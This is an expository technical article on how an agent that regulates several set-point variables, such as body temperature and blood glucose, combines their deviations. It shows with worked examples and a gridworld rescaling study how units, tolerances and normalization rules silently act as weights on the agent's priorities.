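# Units and tolerance ranges when an agent regulates several set-point variables

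## Set points, deviations and the need for a common scale

A homeostatic agent is a system that keeps one or more quantities near target values. The human body, the standard example, holds its core temperature close to 37 °C and its blood glucose close to 5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and a person falls ill or dies if either strays far enough. Some machines work the same way, from room thermostats to experimental robots that ration their own energy. An agent that regulates more than one quantity must sometimes decide which to correct first. If it measures one in degrees and another in millimoles per litre, it needs some way to compare them.

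### Readings, targets and limits

Physiologists call a quantity a regulated variable only if a system both senses it and holds it within limits. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) gives blood pressure as an example, because the body has pressure sensors. Heart rate is not a regulated variable, because no sensor reads it directly. The nervous system changes it to keep blood pressure steady.

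The set point of a regulated variable is its target value. In *Homeostasis and Health*, Bich and Menatti (2025) explain its role with a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with the value the user has set. A mismatch produces an error signal, which starts the heating. This mismatch is the deviation, calculated as the present value minus the set point and expressed in the variable's own unit. A body at 38.5 °C with a set point of 37.0 °C has a deviation of 1.5 °C.

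Biologists disagree about how literally to take the idea of a set point in a living body. Modell and colleagues point out that fever and the daily body clock both move the set point for temperature. The title of *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, a paper that considers blood glucose and calcium, goes further. In one rival theory, a stable level is merely the point where opposing processes balance. The computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), respond that one can always redescribe such a balance as regulation around a set point, with the balance level as the set point. The dispute matters less for an artificial agent because its designer specifies the set point.

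Small deviations do little harm. The tolerance is the largest deviation that the designer treats as acceptable, and the tolerance band is the range of values within it. The failure limit, the value at which the body or machine suffers damage or stops working, is usually much farther from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin put this limit at 45 °C for body temperature, beyond which the organism "can never return".

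Physiology books are of limited help in setting tolerances. The table of regulated variables in Modell and colleagues gives normal ranges for blood glucose (70–110 mg/dL) and potassium (3.5–5.0 milliequivalents per litre), but only single values for core temperature, mean arterial pressure and blood volume. *Introduction to Homeostasis*, a textbook chapter, gives the range for body temperature as "a few degrees above and below" 37 °C, which is wide enough to include a moderate fever.

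### Why regulate instead of maximize

Most artificial agents that learn from experience learn to maximize some quantity, such as points in a game. This works badly when an agent can have too much of that quantity. Someone who treats food as good without limit ends up ill, and a machine that treats paper clips as good without limit has no reason to stop making them. A set point specifies how much is enough, so the agent has little left to gain once every variable is inside its band. If the penalty also grows disproportionately with the size of the deviation, the agent has a reason to turn from a variable that is nearly right to one that is badly wrong.

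A set point gives only partial protection. It limits how much of a quantity the agent wants, but not how much effort the agent spends making sure it has that amount. An agent that must keep exactly one hundred paper clips in a bin could still use all its resources to guard the bin.

In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) reviews designs of this kind and suggests that a machine could regulate its available energy, motor strain, heat load and uncertainty. Each variable has a preferred range, and the agent subtracts a penalty from its task reward when a variable leaves its range. Candia-Rivera hopes that this may prevent success at the task from offsetting internal breakdown. Subtraction alone cannot guarantee that, because a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty.

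The order in which an agent corrects its variables also matters because neglecting one can leave the agent unable to regulate the others. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the word "vulnerability" for a loop in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. A robot with an overheated motor may be unable to reach its charger.

### From deviations to behaviour

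Reinforcement learning is a common way of getting from such a goal to behaviour. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In a simple version, it keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action, shifts that estimate toward what it received, and increasingly favours the actions with higher estimates. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The best policy maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer who starts from a loss (a number that grows as things get worse) can turn it into a reward by rewarding the agent whenever the loss falls. The standard algorithm, however, receives a single number per step, without units such as degrees or millimoles, so someone has to supply an aggregation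 rule, a function that combines the deviations of all the variables into one loss.

The rule that Keramati and Gutkin use is the drive function. Its name comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory of 1943 held that animals find rewarding whatever reduces a bodily need. The function is

$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^{*}$ is its set point, $N$ is the number of variables and $H_t$ stands for all the values together. One takes each deviation without its sign, raises it to the power $n$, adds up the results and takes the $m$-th root. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, $D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$. A meal that brings low glucose back toward its set point earns a positive reward, and the same meal on a full stomach earns a negative one.

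When temperature is the only variable, with $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive is the square of the deviation. Cooling the body from 38.5 to 38.0 °C lowers the drive from 2.25 to 1.00, which gives a reward of 1.25. Cooling it by the same half degree from 37.5 to 37.0 °C gives a reward of only 0.25.

It may seem odd to reward the fall in drive when the aim is to keep the drive itself low. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the two aims coincide. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

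$$D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^{t} D(H_{t+1}).$$

The first term depends only on where the agent starts, so the policy that collects the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of drives. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the second term vanishes, and the agent has no reason to prefer a short path back to the set point over one that passes through dangerous deviations. The proof works for any drive function that is zero at the set point, so it guarantees that the agent will keep $D$ low, but not that $D$ compares the variables sensibly.

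The published versions disagree on the exponents. The 2014 paper requires $n>m>1$. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011), the first version of the theory, uses the same formula with $m>n>2$. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a recent overview, swaps the letters, but its condition is equivalent to the 2014 one.

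The 2014 ordering is correct. With a single variable, the drive is the deviation to the power $n/m$, so food becomes more rewarding as hunger grows only if $n$ is larger than $m$. That effect of hunger is one of the facts about animals that the theory is meant to explain. Requiring $m$ to exceed 1 explains another, that a severe need reduces the reward of satisfying a different one. However, the 2014 paper wrongly states that the drive becomes Euclidean distance when $m=n=1$. That happens at $m=n=2$, as the 2011 paper states, and at $m=n=1$ the drive is the sum of the deviations.

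Neither paper's formula gives the variables weights (multipliers that set how much each one counts) or specifies their units. Each deviation enters the sum as a number without a unit, so one degree of temperature counts as much as one millimole per litre of glucose. This matters little for Keramati and Gutkin's purposes. Their simulations of cooling, drinking and overeating follow one variable at a time, so the problem cannot arise, and their claims about competing needs concern the direction of an effect, which is the same in any unit. But a machine that has to choose between two corrections must also compare the sizes of their effects.

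The omission matters more for their suggestion that the drive also describes probability, with a species occupying low-drive states most often. Taken literally, the unweighted formula then implies that temperature varies exactly as widely in degrees as glucose does in millimoles per litre, which would be true of an animal only by coincidence.

Later work mostly leaves the same gap. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, name body temperature, blood glucose, water and sodium as dimensions of a single space and apply the unweighted formula to it. Yoshida and colleagues require a drive function to have its minimum at the set point and to rise in every direction away from it. These conditions don't fix the variables' relative scales, because a function that meets them still does after any variable is stretched a hundredfold. The factor $\beta$ that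 *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* puts in front of the reward doesn't fix them either, because it multiplies the whole fall in drive.

Some formulas include weights, but someone still has to choose their values. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes weights in a variant that penalizes hunger but not satiety, and Candia-Rivera gives every variable a factor for its importance.

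### What kind of number a deviation is

Before choosing a weight, a designer has to know what the readings stand for. The psychophysicist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal steps are equal differences in temperature but the zero is a convention. An object at 60 °C is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Converting to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and then adding 32, which moves the zero.

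Glucose concentration is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no glucose, and 10 mmol/L is twice 5 mmol/L. Changing the unit only multiplies the value by a constant, which is about 18 when converting from mmol/L to milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The pH is approximately the negative logarithm of the hydrogen ion concentration, so a fall of one unit means ten times as many ions. (Stevens allowed logarithms only for ratio scales. The logarithm of a Celsius reading would depend on where the zero was set.) Modell and colleagues give the normal range for blood both as pH 7.35–7.45 and as 35–45 nanomoles per litre. The choice of scale hardly matters within that range, but it matters more outside it. A fall from pH 7.4 to 7.1 adds about 40 nanomoles per litre, while a rise from 7.4 to 7.7 removes only about 20. An agent that regulates pH with a symmetric drive function treats these changes as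 equally bad, while an agent that regulates the concentration treats the first as twice the deviation of the second, and both calculations are correct.

Subtracting the set point changes the kind of scale. Stevens noted that calendar dates have an arbitrary zero whereas periods of time do not; one period can be double another. Deviations behave like periods. In Fahrenheit, 38.5 °C is 101.3 and 37.0 °C is 98.6, and the difference is 2.7. The 32 has cancelled out and the 9/5 remains:

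$$(ax+b)-(ax^{*}+b)=a(x-x^{*}).$$

A deviation is zero at the set point, whatever scale the original reading uses. A deviation of 3 °C is therefore twice as large as one of 1.5 °C, though it does not necessarily do twice the harm.

A deviation has no natural unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevens later separated ratio scales that have one, such as the counting of eggs, from those that do not. Deviations belong to the second group because the factor $a$ can be chosen freely for each variable. Even a pH deviation has a free factor. Changing the unit of concentration does not affect the deviation, but using natural logarithms instead of base 10 would make it 2.3 times as large.

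### Two deviations and one correction

Suppose, then, that an agent regulates core temperature and blood glucose, and finds both above their set points.

| Variable | Set point | Tolerance | Present value | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 37.0 °C | 0.5 °C | 38.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Blood glucose | 5.0 mmol/L | 1.0 mmol/L | 6.0 mmol/L | 1.0 mmol/L (18 mg/dL) |

The tolerances are illustrative and have no clinical authority, though those for glucose are close to the normal range in Modell and colleagues, which is centred on 90 mg/dL (5.0 mmol/L) and extends about 1.1 mmol/L to either side. The tolerance for temperature is much tighter than the few degrees given in the textbook.

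The agent must choose whether to cool the body or lower its glucose first. The temperature deviation is 1.5 and the glucose deviation is 1.0, so an agent comparing the bare numbers would start with temperature. If the laboratory reported glucose in mg/dL, the same glucose deviation would be 18, and the agent would start with glucose. The tolerances are meant to specify how much deviation matters, but a designer chose those too and could have chosen badly. This leaves open which variable the agent should correct first and what would make that choice right.

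## How the choice of unit acts as a hidden weight

Suppose the agent with a body temperature of 38.5 °C and a glucose level of 6.0 mmol/L squares each deviation and adds the squares. Temperature contributes $1.5^2=2.25$ to the loss and glucose contributes $1.0^2=1.0$, so temperature comes first. If the laboratory reports the same glucose level in mg/dL, the deviation is 18 and its square is 324, so glucose comes first and temperature makes up 0.7% of the total. Dividing each deviation by its tolerance gives 3 for temperature and 1 for glucose, with squares of 9 and 1, so temperature comes first again.

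| Units | Temperature loss | Glucose loss | Temperature's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| °C and mmol/L | 2.25 | 1.00 | 69% |
| °F and mmol/L | 7.29 | 1.00 | 88% |
| °C and mg/dL | 2.25 | 324 | 0.7% |
| °F and mg/dL | 7.29 | 324 | 2.2% |
| Tolerances | 9.00 | 1.00 | 90% |

An agent chooses between actions by how far each one lowers the loss, so the reversal also changes which action it chooses. Suppose one action cools the body by 0.5 °C and another lowers glucose by 0.5 mmol/L. With glucose in mmol/L, cooling lowers the loss by 1.25 and the glucose action by 0.75. With glucose in mg/dL, cooling still lowers the loss by 1.25, but the glucose action lowers it by 243.

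A formula without explicit weights therefore still has implicit ones, as if the designer had set tolerances of 1 °C and 1 mmol/L. Those happen to be fairly close to the tolerances in the example, so the first row of the table puts the variables in a sensible order. If glucose is measured in mg/dL, its implied tolerance is 1 mg/dL, although the normal range in Modell and colleagues extends 20 mg/dL to either side of its centre.

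### The general rule

If someone multiplies a variable by a positive constant $c$, its deviation $d$ grows by the same factor, and its term in a power sum becomes

$$|c\,d|^{n}=c^{n}\,|d|^{n}.$$

Changing the unit has the same effect as applying a weight of $c^n$. For the switch from mmol/L to mg/dL, where $c$ is about 18, the weight is 18 when $n=1$, 324 when $n=2$ and 104,976 when $n=4$. The exponent is meant to make the agent attend to large deviations, but it also magnifies any mistake in the scale.

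A designer who changes the unit after choosing a weight $w$ must replace $w$ with $w/c^n$ to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. Dividing a deviation by a tolerance $\tau$ is the same as giving it a weight of $1/\tau^n$. With squared deviations, the tolerance of 0.5 °C gives temperature a weight of 4, and doubling the tolerance to 1.0 °C cuts the weight to 1.

If the loss consists only of the deviations, scaling them all by the same factor does not change the ranking of states. Multiplying both deviations by 10, for example, multiplies both squares by 100. But when the agent subtracts its penalties from a task reward, as in the designs that Candia-Rivera reviews, a common factor changes how much the body counts relative to the task.

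The root in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function makes the reward for correcting one variable depend on the unit of the other, although it does not change which of two states has the lower drive. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), for example, uses the square root of the summed squared deviations as its drive, without weights. Cooling the body from 38.5 to 38.0 °C then earns a reward of $\sqrt{3.25}-\sqrt{2}\approx0.39$ with glucose in mmol/L, but $\sqrt{326.25}-\sqrt{325}\approx0.035$ with glucose in mg/dL. If every action carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would cool the body in the first case but not in the second.

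Keramati and Gutkin wanted a severe need to reduce the reward for satisfying a different need. The change of unit also reduces that reward, even when no need is severe. Yoshida and colleagues suggest passing the reward to a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state (its Q-value). Such an algorithm learns from the size of the reward, so a reduction caused by a change of unit affects its estimates in the same way as one caused by a severe need.

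### Weights that people state or learn

Writing the weights into the formula makes them visible, but they have no meaning without units. "Temperature counts twice as much as glucose" could mean that a deviation of 1 °C is as bad as a glucose deviation of 2 mmol/L or one of 2 mg/dL, which is 18 times smaller.

Robotics has the same problem. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, describe a vacuuming robot that earns reward for each square foot it cleans and pays penalties for power consumption in kilowatt-hours and for motor effort in newtons or newton-metres. Its designers may know that cleaning matters most and still have no idea which weights would express this, because they also need to know how large each number typically gets. In practice, they resort to trial and error. (Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose a rule meant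 to escape the scale of the rewards altogether.)

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance on comparing policy options, deals with this through "swing weighting", in which a criterion's weight must reflect both its importance and the difference between the best and worst options on it. Applied to the body, this means the designer might ask whether a rise in temperature from 37.0 to 38.5 °C is worse than a rise in glucose from 5.0 to 6.0 mmol/L, which is easier to answer than whether temperature matters more than glucose. The answer doesn't depend on the laboratory's choice of unit, and the designer can use it to calculate the weight in whichever unit the agent uses.

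An agent could also learn its weights from people's preferences, as the system in *MORAL* (2022) does. The learned weights can compensate for the scales that designers happen to choose, so the results depend less on those scales, but they still depend on them to some extent. The system starts with a range of possible weights and narrows it each time a person states a preference. The amount of narrowing depends on the weights multiplied by the rewards, so if the rewards are very large, one stated preference can rule out a large part of the range. To prevent this, *MORAL* divides each reward by the total that an agent already trained on that reward typically collects.

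### Other aggregation rules

Some aggregation rules do not turn a change of unit into a simple weight. The next table gives the penalty for each variable under several rules when temperature is 1.5 °C above its set point and glucose is 1.0 mmol/L above its set point.

| Rule | Temperature (°C) | Glucose (mmol/L) | Glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum, $d$ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Squares, $d^2$ | 2.25 | 1.0 | 324 |
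| Fourth powers, $d^4$ | 5.1 | 1.0 | 104,976 |
| Worst case, largest $d$ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Exponential, $e^{d}-1$ | 3.5 | 1.7 | about 66 million |

The worst-case rule uses only the largest deviation, so the agent attends to temperature when glucose is measured in mmol/L. When glucose is measured in mg/dL, the agent attends to glucose instead, and temperature doesn't affect its choices until the glucose deviation has fallen to 1.5 mg/dL, or 0.08 mmol/L.

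Unlike all of these, an exponential penalty has no constant weight that can undo a change of unit. Multiplying the deviation by 18 turns $e^{d}-1$ into $e^{18d}-1$, which is about 38 million times as large at $d=1$ but only about 18 times as large when $d$ is close to zero. The change of unit therefore alters the penalty's curvature as well as its height. When the unit makes the deviations numerically small, the exponential is almost a straight line, so the rule resembles a linear sum. When the unit makes them large, the biggest deviation dominates the total, and the rule resembles the worst-case rule.

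For the same reason, even scaling all the deviations by the same factor can change the agent's choice. Suppose that in one state temperature is 3 tolerances from its set point and glucose is on target, while in a second state temperature is 2 tolerances away and glucose is 1.5 away. The exponential losses are 19.1 and 9.9, so the agent prefers the second state. If the designer divides all the deviations by 10, the losses become 0.35 and 0.38, and the agent prefers the first. With a sum of squares, the agent prefers the second state at either scale.

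A priority order with a fixed threshold has a different weakness, which is that the threshold's effect depends on the unit of the first variable. Suppose the agent must bring glucose within 2 of its set point before it may attend to temperature. In mmol/L, the deviation of 1.0 is inside the threshold, so the agent cools the body. In mg/dL, the deviation of 18 is outside it, so the agent must bring glucose within 2 mg/dL (0.11 mmol/L) before treating the fever. Multiplying the first variable by $c$ has the same effect as dividing its threshold by $c$. The unit of the second variable makes no difference, since the agent only needs to know which of two temperatures is closer to the set point.

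### Dividing a limited effort

These comparisons show which variable comes first, but an agent can often work on several at once. When it does, the effect of a wrong scale depends on what the agent leaves uncorrected when its effort runs out.

Suppose a program divides each deviation by its tolerance, 0.5 °C for temperature and 1.0 mmol/L for glucose. The laboratory switches to mg/dL, and someone changes the glucose set point from 5.0 to 90 but leaves the tolerance at 1.0. Every glucose deviation now looks 18 times as large as it should. The body is at 38.5 °C with a glucose level of 8.0 mmol/L, so both variables are 3 true tolerances above their set points. The agent has four units of effort, each of which removes one true tolerance of either deviation. Using two units on each variable would bring both to the edge of their tolerance bands.

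Let $x$ be the temperature deviation that remains and $y$ the glucose deviation that remains, both in true tolerances. The agent minimizes

$$x^{n}+(c\,y)^{n}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x+y=R,$$

where $R$ is the total that its effort cannot remove, here $6-4=2$. If $n$ is greater than 1, the agent does best when the last bit of effort would lower the loss equally in either place. That means setting the two derivatives equal:

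$$n\,x^{n-1}=n\,c^{n}\,y^{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x}{y}=c^{\,n/(n-1)}.$$

Taking a root of the sum does not change this, because whatever minimizes the sum also minimizes its root. For $c=18$, the ratio $x/y$ is 324 when $n=2$ and about 47 when $n=4$. As $n$ grows, the exponent $n/(n-1)$ approaches 1, so the ratio approaches 18. The worst-case rule gives a ratio of 18 because it makes $x$ equal to $18y$.

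| Rule, with $c=18$ | Temperature left (tolerances) | Glucose left (tolerances) | Final temperature | Final glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 2.00 | 0 | 38.00 °C | 5.00 mmol/L |
| Squares | 1.99 | 0.006 | 38.00 °C | 5.01 mmol/L |
| Fourth powers | 1.96 | 0.04 | 37.98 °C | 5.04 mmol/L |
| Worst case | 1.89 | 0.11 | 37.95 °C | 5.11 mmol/L |
| Exponential | 2.00 | 0 | 38.00 °C | 5.00 mmol/L |

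The linear sum is a special case because its derivatives are constant. Removing one tolerance of glucose lowers the loss by 18, and removing one tolerance of temperature lowers it by 1, however much of either remains. The agent therefore puts no effort into temperature until glucose is exactly on target. With three units of effort or fewer, it would ignore temperature entirely. An error of 1% would have the same result as an error of 1,700%, because any difference between the two reductions makes the agent correct the variable with the larger one first. With the correct tolerance, it would have no preference and might split its effort in any way.

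The exponential rule also corrects glucose completely here. Unlike a square, the exponential has a nonzero slope at the set point, so removing even the last trace of a glucose deviation seems worth more than a large improvement in temperature.

Raising the exponent does little to protect the agent. The final temperatures differ by only 0.05 °C, and all of them are almost twice as far from the set point as the tolerance allows. The ratio falls from 324 to 18 mostly because the agent leaves slightly more glucose uncorrected.

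The exponent makes more difference when the unit error is small. Suppose the glucose unit is correct but the thermometer reports Fahrenheit, and someone has updated the set point to 98.6 but left the tolerance at 0.5. Temperature deviations now look 1.8 times as large as they are, so the agent corrects temperature at the expense of glucose. Glucose ends at 7.0 mmol/L under a linear sum, 6.5 under squares, 6.4 under fourth powers and 6.3 under the worst-case rule. All four values are outside the glucose band, which ends at 6.0.

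The derivation assumes that both variables are equally easy to correct. If correcting glucose by one tolerance took $k$ units of effort, the ratio under a power sum would be $(c^{n}/k)^{1/(n-1)}$, so a larger $k$ would offset part of the error in glucose's scale. Under the worst-case rule, the ratio would remain $c$ for any $k$.

### A rescaling experiment

*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tests how learning agents behave when one of their objectives changes scale. The paper was first presented at a workshop in 2021, revised as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. Newer evidence comes from training language models, but this study is small enough that the effect of each factor is easy to follow.

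The agents move around four gridworlds, which are simple maps made of squares. Each has a primary objective, such as delivering bottles quickly, and an "alignment" objective, which penalizes damage done on the way. In the Sokoban map, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, which is quick but irreversible, or to the side, which takes more steps but can be undone. Two of the other maps involve carrying bottles that the agent may drop, and the fourth has doors that it should close behind it.

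Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every condition 100 times. They ran each map at its original scale and then with one objective multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They compared the results using a separate score that the agents never received as a reward. The scores below are averages over all of training in Sokoban. Under the thresholded rule, the agent satisfies the alignment objective up to a fixed threshold before considering the primary one.

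| Factor | Linear sum, alignment rescaled | Linear sum, primary rescaled | Thresholded, alignment rescaled | Thresholded, primary rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −14.98 | 10.82 | −14.97 | 10.77 |
| 0.1 | −14.99 | −14.95 | −14.95 | 10.82 |
| 1 (original) | −14.97 | −14.97 | 10.76 | 10.76 |
| 10 | −14.95 | −14.98 | 10.72 | 10.88 |
| 100 | 10.86 | −14.97 | 10.49 | 10.82 |

The linear sum failed at the original scale but succeeded when the alignment objective counted 100 times as much. When the researchers switched learning off and tested the finished agents, those trained with the linear sum scored −4 at the original scale and 40 at the larger one, so they had learned different behaviour at the two scales. Slow learning therefore does not explain the failure.

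If a change of scale acts as a weight, multiplying one objective by a factor should have the same effect as dividing the other by that factor. The results for the linear sum fit this prediction on all four maps, where every such pair of conditions differed by less than 0.2. For example, multiplying alignment by 100 gave 10.86, and dividing the primary objective by 100 gave 10.82.

Another of their rules can be used to test the exponent. It adds the primary objective unchanged and subtracts the square of the alignment objective. Smith and colleagues intended this rule for measures such as the distance from a homeostatic set point. With $n=2$, multiplying the alignment objective by 10 should be equivalent to dividing the primary objective by 100, not by 10.

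| Map | Original scale | Alignment × 10 | Primary ÷ 100 | Primary ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.43 | 6.32 | 6.34 | 2.46 |
| Doors | −0.48 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 5.39 |
| Sokoban | −14.98 | 10.88 | 10.91 | −14.96 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.71 | 27.62 | 27.73 | 28.66 |

The two middle columns agree closely, as the rule predicts. The last map adds little, because scale hardly affects this agent there.

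Multiplying one objective by 100 is not equivalent to dividing the other by 100 under a rule that applies an exponential to losses and a logarithm to gains. With breakable bottles, this rule scored −3.49 with alignment multiplied by 100 and 5.51 with the primary objective divided by 100, although the ratio between the objectives was the same. In Sokoban the scores were 3.76 and 10.86. One would expect such differences if rescaling changes the curvature of the penalty as well as its weight. Multiplying the primary objective by 10 lowered the score with breakable bottles only from 6.54 to 6.51, and multiplying it by 100 lowered it to 6.40. The logarithm explains why these changes were small. For large gains, $\ln(cx+1)$ is close to $\ln c+\ln x$, so a bigger factor mostly adds a constant that does not affect the choice.

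The effect of a curved rule also depends on when the agent applies it. Ten penalties of 1 come to about 17 if the agent applies the exponential to each one and adds the results, but about 22,000 if it applies the exponential to their total. When Smith and colleagues applied the functions to individual rewards instead of Q-values, the exponential and logarithmic rule lost its advantage over the thresholded rule in the breakable bottles task and did much worse than the thresholded rule in Doors.

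Rescaling the primary objective hardly affected the thresholded rule on any of the maps. The rule failed in Sokoban and Doors when the alignment objective shrank to a tenth of its size, presumably because damage no longer exceeded the fixed threshold. With unbreakable bottles, its score fell from 27.09 to 14.60 when the alignment objective was multiplied by 100. An agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way, and at the larger scale that risk may have been enough to cross the threshold. So much caution is a mistake here because the agent can pick an unbreakable bottle up again.

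The score that separates success from failure also contains an exchange rate. Smith and colleagues counted one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of the primary objective, depending on the map, whereas the linear sum at its original scale counts them equally. The score deducts 10 points for an open door, and of the five alignment scales tested in Doors, the linear sum did best at 10 times the original. The score deducts 50 points for a broken bottle, and with breakable bottles the linear sum did best at 100 times the original. The linear sum succeeded where its scale was close to the exchange rate in the score, which Smith and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

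## Removing the unit by percentage, range or statistical spread

A designer can remove the unit by dividing each deviation by another quantity in the same unit:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-x_i^{*}}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading, $x_i^{*}$ its set point and $K_i$ the divisor. If a change of unit multiplies the deviation and the divisor by the same factor, the normalized deviation $z_i$ stays the same.

Dividing a deviation by a tolerance removes its unit, but the designer must first decide how much deviation is harmful. Dividing by the set point, the range of observed values, or the spread of past readings also removes the unit and requires no such decision. However, each of these divisors $K_i$ still acts as a weight of $1/K_i^{n}$ in a power sum with exponent $n$, so it sets the agent's priorities even if it is unrelated to harm.

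### Percentages of the set point

Goal programming, a branch of operations research that looks for the plan closest to a list of targets, has dealt with this problem for decades. The method grew out of a 1955 paper on executive pay at General Electric. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, write each goal as

$$f_i(x)+n_i-p_i=t_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is what plan $x$ achieves, $t_i$ is the target, $n_i$ is the shortfall and $p_i$ is the excess. They compare adding up raw deviations to adding kilos of potatoes to pints of beer. Even when the units match, large targets can dominate the sum. Missing a target of 1,000 litres by 1% adds 10 to the total, while missing a target of 5 litres by half adds only 2.5. González-Pachón and Romero therefore divide each deviation by a normalizing factor and multiply it by a preference weight. They suggest the target itself as the factor,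 which turns every deviation into a percentage.

This works for glucose. A reading of 6.0 mmol/L is 20% above the set point of 5.0, and the same reading in mg/dL, 108, is 20% above 90. It does not work for the fever of 38.5 °C:

| Scale | Set point | Deviation | Percentage of set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 37.0 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| Fahrenheit | 98.6 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| Kelvin | 310.15 | 1.5 | 0.5% |

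The difference between a Celsius temperature and its set point does not depend on the scale's arbitrary zero, but dividing that difference by the set point makes the result depend on it. Percentages are meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. The 0.5% figure is therefore the only one in the table that does not depend on a convention. It is no more useful than the others, because the distance between body temperature and absolute zero has no bearing on how much fever a person can survive.

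If the agent measures deviations as percentages of the set points, it corrects glucose before the fever on all three temperature scales. In Celsius, the failure limit for body temperature, 45 °C, is 21.6% above the set point. The agent would treat this as equal to a glucose level of 6.08 mmol/L, which is also 21.6% above its set point but barely outside the tolerance band. In kelvin, the same failure limit would count only as much as a glucose level of 5.13 mmol/L, well inside the band.

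An error cannot be expressed as a percentage of a set point of zero. If a freezer set to 0 °F (−17.8 °C) is 2 °C too warm, the error is 11% of the set point in Celsius (ignoring the minus sign) and 0.8% in kelvin, but calculating it in Fahrenheit would mean dividing by zero. For a robot that balances upright, with a target tilt of zero degrees, no sensible change of scale avoids the problem. González-Pachón and Romero recommend another normalization in such cases and refer readers to a survey by Tamiz, Jones and Romero, *Goal programming for decision making*, for the alternatives.

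The preference weights could in principle correct for the problems with percentages. *The double role of the weight factor in the goal programming model* (2004) distinguishes two uses of a weight: converting deviations to a common measure and expressing the decision-maker's preferences. Percentages of a Celsius reading mix the two again. For a linear sum of percentages to rank states as the tolerances would, the weights on temperature and glucose must be 74 and 5 in Celsius, about 110 and 5 in Fahrenheit, and 620 and 5 in kelvin. The designer would have to change the weights whenever the temperature scale changed, even if the preferences stayed the same.

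### The range of observed values

Range normalization (also called min-max normalization) uses the best and worst values on the list of options:

$$z=\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}},$$

where $L$ is an option's loss on one variable. The best value becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. Both differences cancel an arbitrary zero, so Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same result, and a set point of zero causes no trouble. The difficulty is that the result depends on which options happen to be on the list.

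Suppose an agent is considering three plans, A, B and C. Each would leave temperature a few tenths of a degree from its set point and glucose a few tenths of a millimole per litre from its own. The agent normalizes both losses by their ranges and adds them. Then it thinks of a fourth plan, D.

| Plan | Temperature loss | Glucose loss | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
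| B | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 60 | – | 2.0 |

Without D, A's total is 1.0 and B's is 0.4, so the agent prefers B. With D on the list, A's total is 0.1 and B's is 0.4, so it prefers A. A and B have not changed, and the agent would never choose D, which is no better than any other plan on either variable. But D widens the range of glucose losses from 6 to 60, which cuts the weight on glucose to a tenth of what it was. Any added plan with a glucose loss above 15 would also reverse the preference, because A beats B whenever $6/R$ is less than 0.4, where $R$ is the range of glucose losses. Dividing by the tolerances instead gives A a total of 0.6 and B a total of 0.8, with or without D.

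An agent that generates plans by random search will produce some terrible ones, and the worst plan it finds will tend to be worse the longer it searches. With range normalization, the agent's priorities would therefore depend on how long it had searched.

A narrow range causes the opposite problem. Suppose one plan leaves the body at 41 °C with glucose on target, and another leaves temperature on target with glucose 0.02 mmol/L too high. Each plan scores 1 on one variable and 0 on the other, so they tie. This happens whenever there are only two plans and each is better on one of two variables. If all the plans give the same value for a variable, its range is zero and the formula fails because it divides by the range.

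Decision analysts call the effect of plan D a rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of these reversals to Belton and Gear. They showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the original ones in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that scores options by comparing them in pairs. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, attributes a reversal in a supplier-selection example to the normalization step.

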